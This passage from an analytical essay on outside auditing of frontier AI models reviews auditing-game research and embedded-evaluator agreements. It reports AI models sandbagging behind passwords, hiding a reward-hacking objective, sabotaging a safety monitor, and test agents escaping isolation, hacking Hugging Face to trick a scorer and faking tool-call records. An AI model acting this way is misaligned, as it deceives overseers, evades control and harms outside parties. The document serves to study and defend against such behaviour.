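Vetting also achieves little if approved users sell their access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that some attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. That access may have come from ordinary accounts, so the report doesn't show that approved users of either program have sold theirs. An investigator could check by buying access from a reseller and sending requests that the model answers only for vetted accounts, but resellers often pass off one model as another, so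 the result could mislead.

Both companies forbid unapproved resale. OpenAI bars customers from reselling Daybreak access or passing it on through their own products, and it accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a security firm offers its clients, and the clients may not prompt the model themselves. From December 15, even its lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which are easy to share.

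These measures make it harder to share a login, but an approved user can still log in and accept payment to enter a stranger's requests. The usage logs might show one account being used on the systems of a dozen unrelated companies. An honest security-testing firm's logs would look much the same, so an auditor would also have to ask for the contracts.

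## Experiments that vary what the auditor can see

Auditors need records to find out who uses a model, but it is less clear how much deeper access helps them study the model's own behavior. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access mainly by comparing what different techniques can do. Researchers have since tested the idea with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. Because the organizers know what the flaw is, they can count successes and compare auditors who had different access, which nobody can do in an audit of a real product.

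### The hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, make systematic mistakes that the model can learn to exploit. They gave their model the secret aim of pleasing reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes, and trained it not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found the aim. The team that missed it had only API access, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

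This result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but the experiment had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the API-only team. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes rerunning the game with AI agents in place of human teams. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn the model's internal signals into something a person can read. A single agent found the aim in 13 percent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data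 search were key to winning, which suggests the two kinds of access complement each other. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on new problems.

Anthropic later built a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that simple black-box methods did not uncover the aim. It also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate "features" that people can try to label. One feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the reward models' mistakes. But Anthropic already knew the aim, and it was unsure whether this clue would have helped an auditor who did not.

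*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some evidence on what auditors can find from training data alone. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favor a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Black-box auditors found nothing until they knew which politician the model favored, and rarely succeeded even then. An AI monitor that read a sample of the training data flagged planted examples, even when they made up only a few percent of the data. The samples were small, though, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might disguise the data.

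### When extra tools did not help

Most of these games use one or a few models, so the results may depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to reduce this problem. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, once with example conversations and once with documents describing the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It won if any of its ten final guesses was right.

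With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. One supplied the opening words of the model's answers, another had the model write the user's next message, and the third had it continue plain text outside the chat format. For each tool, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat. For example, in two thirds of the runs where the auditor had the plain-text tool, it never used the tool.

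White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3 percent. With this tool applied, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted its limited budget on false leads. On the hardest quarter of the models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than about two points.

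Which tools helped depended on the behavior. Some models expressed skepticism about AI regulation when asked about specific laws. On one such model, the auditor noticed this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat, in eight when it had a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 when it could supply the opening of the model's answers. Other models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this, but when it had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

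These results are good evidence that a clever black-box method can beat a crude white-box one, but weaker evidence that outsiders can manage with their usual access. "Black-box" here included control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chatbot account doesn't offer. A more capable auditor might also make better use of the internal signals, since in several cases Haiku failed to interpret relevant evidence that the tools revealed.

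Black-box tests can be enough when a model does not hide its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal the sabotage. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated thousands of test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur that had to fix a crashing safety monitor responded by deleting the patterns the monitor searched for.

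The automated agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed unrelated bad behavior. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and an extra hour of reading would have helped this audit more than extra access.

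All of these games use planted behaviors, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases in clinical settings and found that how much an internal tool revealed depended on the bias and on how the model turned out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones.

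### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may be underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. The UK AI Security Institute led the project, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two from Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on most tests, and its password was a string of unused symbols before the instructions. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the list of available tools. The other three models performed as well as they could, but the red team had made them look suspicious.

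A blue team of similar size had each model's weights but did not know how the red team had trained it. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also retrain the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | With training |
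|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right about only one model, Oak. It wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It also wrongly suspected Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The team had the same Llama model as a trusted reference, but it expected Yew to be more capable and took ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules required at least 90 percent confidence for each sandbagger.

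Black-box methods failed against Cedar because it made the same kinds of mistakes as a real weaker model. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any produced a suspicious jump in scores, but harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did. In an earlier practice game with simpler sandbaggers, the team caught one by reading its transcripts, because some of its mistakes were obviously intentional.

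Internal signals gave a better answer, but the blue team didn't trust them. The team trained linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's newer classifiers, to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar clearly higher dishonesty scores across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had planned. Maple's scores looked high at first because the blue team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when it used more. The probes did not work at all on Oak, though the team was able to discover this by checking whether the probes reacted when it told the model to underperform.

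Training worked best. For each test, the team took one correct solution from a stronger model and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its mind. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, where a later check showed that Oak would have gained 35 percentage points. Neither training on other tasks nor training Oak to stop refusing requests improved its hacking, so an auditor has to train the model on the specific ability being tested.

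Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on a test of graduate-level science, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Oak's potential gain was also misleading, since the password raised its hacking score by only 13 points. One example was enough to bring out hidden ability, but an improvement did not show whether the model had been hiding anything. That may not matter much in an audit of dangerous capabilities, because the developer needs to know what the model can do more than why it failed at first.

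Even with training, the blue team classified only two of the five models correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would do at least that well 81 percent of the time. The second phase also doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the team had already spent 160 hours on the same models. The individual methods are more informative than the score, and *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a forum post about the study, recommends reading such games that way.

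After the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, they tried several other methods. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved a sandbagger's score, but it was resource-intensive and unreliable. Sparse autoencoders produced some suspicious features, such as one about acknowledging possible errors, but the researchers acknowledged that these left a lot of room for interpretation. The success of training may not carry over to future models, because a model that underperforms because of its own goals could be harder to unlock than one with a password.

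### Trading access for data and computing

Auditing games usually compare a few packages of access. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho instead varied three resources separately: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computation it could use. They trained small neural networks to do the audits in place of humans, and used network size to represent the amount of computation. They ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random choices.

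The first task was to estimate whether a classifier treats two groups differently. If the classifier's prediction for a person *x* is *f*(*x*), the fairness gap is

Δ = | average *f*(*x*) for group 1 − average *f*(*x*) for group 0 |

An auditor can see everything in this formula from the outside. More queries reduced the error much more than deeper access did. With a reasonably large auditing network, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger network also helped, especially when it had plenty of data.

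The other two tasks were to detect falsified answers and to detect lies. Goyal and colleagues scored both by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for membership inference. Here it is the probability that a random lie gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest answer. Suppose a detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

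To study falsified answers, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who receives one query but secretly reports the model's response to another. They chose substitute queries for which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Auditors who saw only the prediction had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computation they had. A yes or no doesn't show which query produced it, so auditors have nothing to compare it with unless they already know how the model should answer.

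Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer closest to the output added another 0.06. The middle hidden layer added almost nothing, but the one closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retained information about the original query. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, so detection was still not reliable at typical budgets. The experiment also assumes that the developer hands over the real activations for the substituted query. A determined developer could try to invent a consistent set of activations, though this would be harder than changing one answer.

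The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be honest or to deceive. The auditing network saw the question and answer but not the instructions. These are the average AUROCs:

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
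|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Outputs and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer with 100 transcripts was therefore slightly better than 30 times as many transcripts without it. Each further hidden layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a network 25 times as large added at most 0.035. A developer worried about trade secrets could reasonably offer one hidden layer and keep the rest private. A developer that refuses to do that could offer many more transcripts instead, which would provide most of the same benefit.

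But how far extra data can replace deeper access differs between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and extra data could fully replace them. A regulator that based its access requirement on tests of Gemma would therefore require too little access to Mistral.

The detector also scored high only on the kind of lie it had trained on. With full access and the most data, its average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on new kinds. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5 percent of honest answers, the auditor would catch about 95 percent of the familiar kind of lie and about 15 percent of the new kinds.

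More access or training data sometimes made detection worse. In one new kind of lie, models changed their answer to a multiple-choice question because the user seemed to have harmful intentions. Detection of these lies was best when the auditor saw only the outputs and their probabilities, and it fell as hidden layers were added. Across the new kinds of lies, detectors that could see hidden layers generally got slightly worse once they had more than about 560 training transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors were learning to recognize an instruction to lie instead of lying itself. A larger network still helped a little.

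The study's charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so a real auditor, who gets one try, should expect somewhat worse results. Other methods with the same access might outperform these small networks. The fairness and falsification tests used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their results are weak evidence about language models.

### What extra access is worth

Auditors can ignore extra access, so in principle it cannot reduce what they are able to find, but in practice they have limited time and can be misled. Haiku followed false leads from an honesty tool, the blue team in the sandbagging game had a useful signal but did not trust it, and the lie detectors learned patterns specific to their training examples. The evidence supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient for some audits, but not the broader view that each additional level of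 access improves every audit.

Auditors should therefore choose what access to request based on the question they want to answer. If the answer depends only on outputs, as with the fairness gap, it is better to request more queries. More queries of the same kind may not help when two different systems could produce the same outputs, as with falsified answers or a good imitation of a weak model. Before relying on an internal signal, auditors also need to test it on models where they already know the truth, including harmless models with unusual behavior. A developer could help by supplying such models along with the one under audit.

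### An experiment on the safeguards themselves

None of these experiments tests the four safeguard layers directly. In the games, auditors try to find a planted behavior or a hidden ability. Goyal and colleagues vary access to activations but not to the weights, training data or internal documents, though they suggest extending their method to all of these. Nobody in these studies had to work out whether a refusal came from a data filter or a classifier, or whether a customer list was complete.

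A direct test could start with one chatbot and a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as the medical text that Rathi and Radford used. The organizers would build 16 versions of the chatbot, one for every on-or-off combination of the four safeguards: data filter, refusal training, classifier, and restricted accounts. They would also add cases meant to mislead the auditor, such as a model that lacks the knowledge only because it is small, a classifier that runs on the website but not in the API, or records describing a filter that the developer applied to only half of the data.

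All auditors would then get black-box access, and the organizers would randomly assign each one to also receive the weights, the documents, both, or neither. Everyone would get the same number of hours, because reading documents takes time that an auditor could spend on attacks. For each safeguard, the auditors would estimate the probability that it is present and that it covers every route to the model. They would also predict the effort needed to bypass or remove it, and the organizers could check those predictions against their own attacks.

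The scoring should punish false confidence, which did so much damage in the sandbagging game. A simple rule is to square the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the filter exists and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no filter, an auditor who is 90 percent sure there is one gets a penalty of 0.81, while an auditor who has no idea and says 50 percent gets 0.25.

The main obstacle is the number of audits. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 75 percent correct, the organizers would need about 58 independent audits for each of the four packages, or 232 in total. If each audit took 160 hours, as the first phase of the sandbagging game did, the experiment would require about 37,000 hours of expert work. AI agents could do most of the audits, and a few human teams could check whether agents need the same kinds of access as people. Comparing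 access to weights with access to documents would be especially useful, because a developer may be willing to offer only one of them.

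## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI: records, logs and staff

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders testing OpenAI's public products could hardly have predicted or explained the attack. The model that did most of it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Most of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records, and the company let three outside researchers read some of them.

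### Six days on site

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI, totaling six days, between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents worked together and whether they tried to hide what they did.

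OpenAI gave the outside evaluators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. The evaluators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not send prompts to the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too.

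The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking for information about the automatic scorer, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

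Investigators who get their records from the company they are investigating also have to consider what those records leave out. For the first two visits, OpenAI chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the team questioned whether the transcripts were complete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

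To check the larger set, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. An auditor can run the same check wherever a company keeps two records of the same events, as long as nobody has trimmed both in the same way. With a sample of only 100, though, even if every message had matched, up to 3 percent of messages could still come from agents outside the set, by the 3/*n* rule. The check would also miss agents that communicated only through other channels.

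The agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts, in which the agent ran a different command from the one on record. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. A bigger worry is that agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines hosting the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. The team thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

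Reading the transcripts was another bottleneck. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In total, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the team could only spot-check. The team used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and still could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

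The result is good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of why. The work did not cover how the behavior arose in training, the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it was not their job to test this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for a broader investigation to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's countermeasures would work, which could take weeks or months.

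OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their editing decisions. This admission makes the factual findings easier to trust, but readers can infer little from the report's friendly tone towards OpenAI.

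### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for developers to pace their work on the most capable models, starting with embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company and can see material it normally reserves for staff. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

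Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had been arguing that tests of a finished model come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models are also increasingly able to tell tests from real use. Apollo's *All Governances Papers* warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well for the evaluators and differently afterwards.

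Pledges of access can still come to little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists ways this could happen: evaluators may not get the access they need, they may have too few resources, or the company may ignore their findings when it makes decisions. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to test specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they hold. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four such claims, all about subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the systems that align or control it or its successors:

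1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Its conditions included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but harder to justify when the finding is that one of the company's safety claims was false.

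On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and a thread on X. The table compares both sets of terms with the August investigation.

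| | August investigation (Wijk and colleagues) | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days on site, three researchers | Four months, six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Questions | What the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid it | The four claims about subversion | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
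| Materials | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, talks with staff | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | None, but free computing credits | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
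| Redaction | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
| Staff statements | Cited without names, subject to the same redaction | Only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts independently | – |

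Apollo has far more time than the August team had. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, while six people working ordinary weeks for four months have about 4,000. So what Apollo can learn will depend more on what OpenAI lets it see.

METR's first task is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR chooses what to investigate within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting models' internal signals, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and the description of the role supports his view.

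The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious one in Transluce's agreement. An internal prototype drove most of the Hugging Face attack, and under these terms Transluce could not have published its findings on that model. Its complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. The committee can act on the report, but the public will not see the full version. Transluce can still disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

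None of this is what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

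OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12. He worries that OpenAI is quietly backing away from the pledge, though he welcomes the pilots because nobody forced the company to run them.

### What evaluators can do with a conversation

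Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, which is hard to work out from the records themselves. But under its agreement, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team and is not on a pre-approved list. According to NPR, OpenAI responded that assessors can also ask to talk to other employees.

Apollo also needs an attestation, or formal confirmation, from OpenAI before it can publish something it learned only from a conversation. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo has no access to those records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

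The rule has some justification, because engineers misremember things and a company should not have to answer in public for a casual remark. An attestation is also stronger evidence than the remark, since the company has formally vouched for it. But the rule gives OpenAI a great deal of control over the claims that cannot be settled from its records. A fairer version would set a deadline for OpenAI's answer and let Apollo publish the subject of any attestation OpenAI refuses to give.

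Staff also have to feel free to talk. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI has since dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Wang and Balesni. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the company's handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak and weakened its work with outsiders. The three say they acted within the working norms of the time. This is one side of a dispute, but even a mistaken belief that talking to evaluators is risky would make interviews less useful.

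### "One part of one model's training"

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said discussions were continuing, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

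Chen's answer does not make clear what Apollo could see at the time. The word "initial" suggests that more access might follow, and OpenAI had always planned the assessment in two stages. But for the first stage alone, the company had promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints and monitoring systems. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo has much less access than OpenAI announced.

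Nightingale made the same point in a memo and judged that the access was not enough to assess Apollo's claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

A narrow scope especially weakens claims that something did not happen. Apollo could read every record from one stage of one model's training, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether another stage had rewarded subversion. It would know even less about whether a model had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it, because that evidence is in the logs of internal use. A single bad example would refute the claim, but Apollo can find one only if OpenAI gives it access to the records or logs that contain it.

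### Anthropic and the Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic made its pledge first, but there is less to report about how it has carried it out. In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that this worried researchers, who saw it as a sign that AI might soon build more powerful AI without people. The assessment shows that outsiders can make important information about Anthropic public, but not, by itself, that Anthropic has given anyone the access an employee has.

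METR had tried a different arrangement in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies involved had to approve the disclosure of private evidence, but they had no editorial control over the report. This distinction is useful because a company may have good reasons to keep a transcript secret, but no similarly good reason to control the conclusions of an outsider who has read it.

As written, OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are close to this model. Transluce has editorial control, and Apollo's terms forbid redactions made only to hide an unfavorable finding. Both are better than the terms for METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which let OpenAI block some conclusions. But OpenAI still approves the evidence, and if it releases the reassuring transcripts and withholds the worrying ones, the evaluator's conclusion will look weakly supported even if it is correct. Evaluators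 should say how much of the evidence behind each conclusion they had to leave out.

### Which layers the evaluators examine

The November pilots focus on the model weights and the training that shapes them. Apollo will look at what training rewarded, METR will search a training run for misbehavior, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' internal signals. This work mostly examines whether a model might act against its developer. That is a separate question from whether it refuses to help a customer make a weapon, and good results on one are weak evidence about the other.

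The evaluators also examine part of the serving system: the monitors that look for misbehavior by the models. Apollo's access is supposed to include these monitors and the behavior they flagged, and METR has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of them. The published plans do not include attacking the classifiers that stop customers from getting help with weapons or hacking, or checking that those classifiers run on every route to a model.

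The published questions don't cover pretraining filters or customer access. Apollo may see relevant training data, but it needs the data to find out what training rewarded, so it has little reason to check which virology papers a filter removed. Nobody is assigned to sample the approval files for OpenAI's Daybreak program or trace sessions back to approved users. Outsiders depend most on documents for these two layers, and a small team could learn a lot about either in a few weeks.

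An embedded team could start by checking the filter, if OpenAI gave it the filtering code and random samples of the removed and retained documents. Finding no dangerous papers among 3,000 retained documents would put the dangerous share below about 0.1 percent. In a dataset of a billion documents, that could still be a million papers, so the team should also search the whole dataset for known dangerous ones. The team could do all this without access to Slack or an unreleased model.

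### The case against deep access

Competitors would pay a great deal to learn how OpenAI trains its models, and evaluators who change jobs could take that knowledge with them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are standard and should help. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they read. OpenAI already accepts this in part. It let the August team read more than a thousand raw transcripts but quote only 30 short passages.

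A company can call almost anything a secret. In August, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it redacted part of the name that one agent had given itself. It may have had a good reason, since other agents' names contained task numbers, but an outsider cannot judge whether it did. A neutral person with security clearance from the company and no stake in the report could review disputed redactions. Under Transluce's agreement, disputed redactions go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is more independent but still part of OpenAI's governance.

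Security is a stronger objection, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview included someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. OpenAI lowers the risk by screening Transluce's staff and having them work on site, on OpenAI's devices. The added risk also seems small compared with what companies already accept, since about 50,000 people used Anthropic's contractor platforms and Apollo is sending only six people. Secrecy also creates security risks, as OpenAI's staff had missed a break-in by their own agents for a week.

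Privacy matters more for some layers than for others. The August transcripts recorded agents taking a test, so they raised few concerns about customer privacy. An audit of classifiers or access rules would involve real conversations, some of them about illnesses or unfixed software flaws. Auditors can often avoid reading these. Traffic counts alone would probably have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and for other questions a sample with names removed may be enough. Slack messages are harder to share, because employees did not write them for outsiders. Letting evaluators request messages about a particular safety decision would be a reasonable compromise.

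The hardest objection to answer comes from the evaluators themselves. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and other evaluators may not be either. Refusing payment removes only part of this dependence, because the company still supplies the computing, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Companies can also offer money in other forms. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

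The best defense so far is "meta-transparency", Apollo's term for the right to tell the public about the limits on its work. Apollo's December complaint shows that it is willing to speak up about access even while negotiating with OpenAI. This right helps readers judge how far to trust a report, but it doesn't get the evaluators any more evidence. A commenter on the forum version of the August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted evaluators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, with a legal duty to grant it after serious incidents. An airline cannot refuse an investigation because the board's last report was harsh.

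## What the law lets outsiders demand

Evaluators who work by invitation depend on a company's goodwill, but a law can require the company to allow evaluation. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most capable AI models, and a bill in the US Congress would go further than the state laws. None of them gives customers, journalists or academics the right to inspect a model. They give powers to officials and, in Illinois, to an auditor whom the developer hires. Everyone else is entitled only to what the developer must publish.

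Suppose a developer announces that its biological-weapons classifiers cover all its public products. A few blocked requests on one website cannot confirm this, because the claim is about every product.

### The European Union

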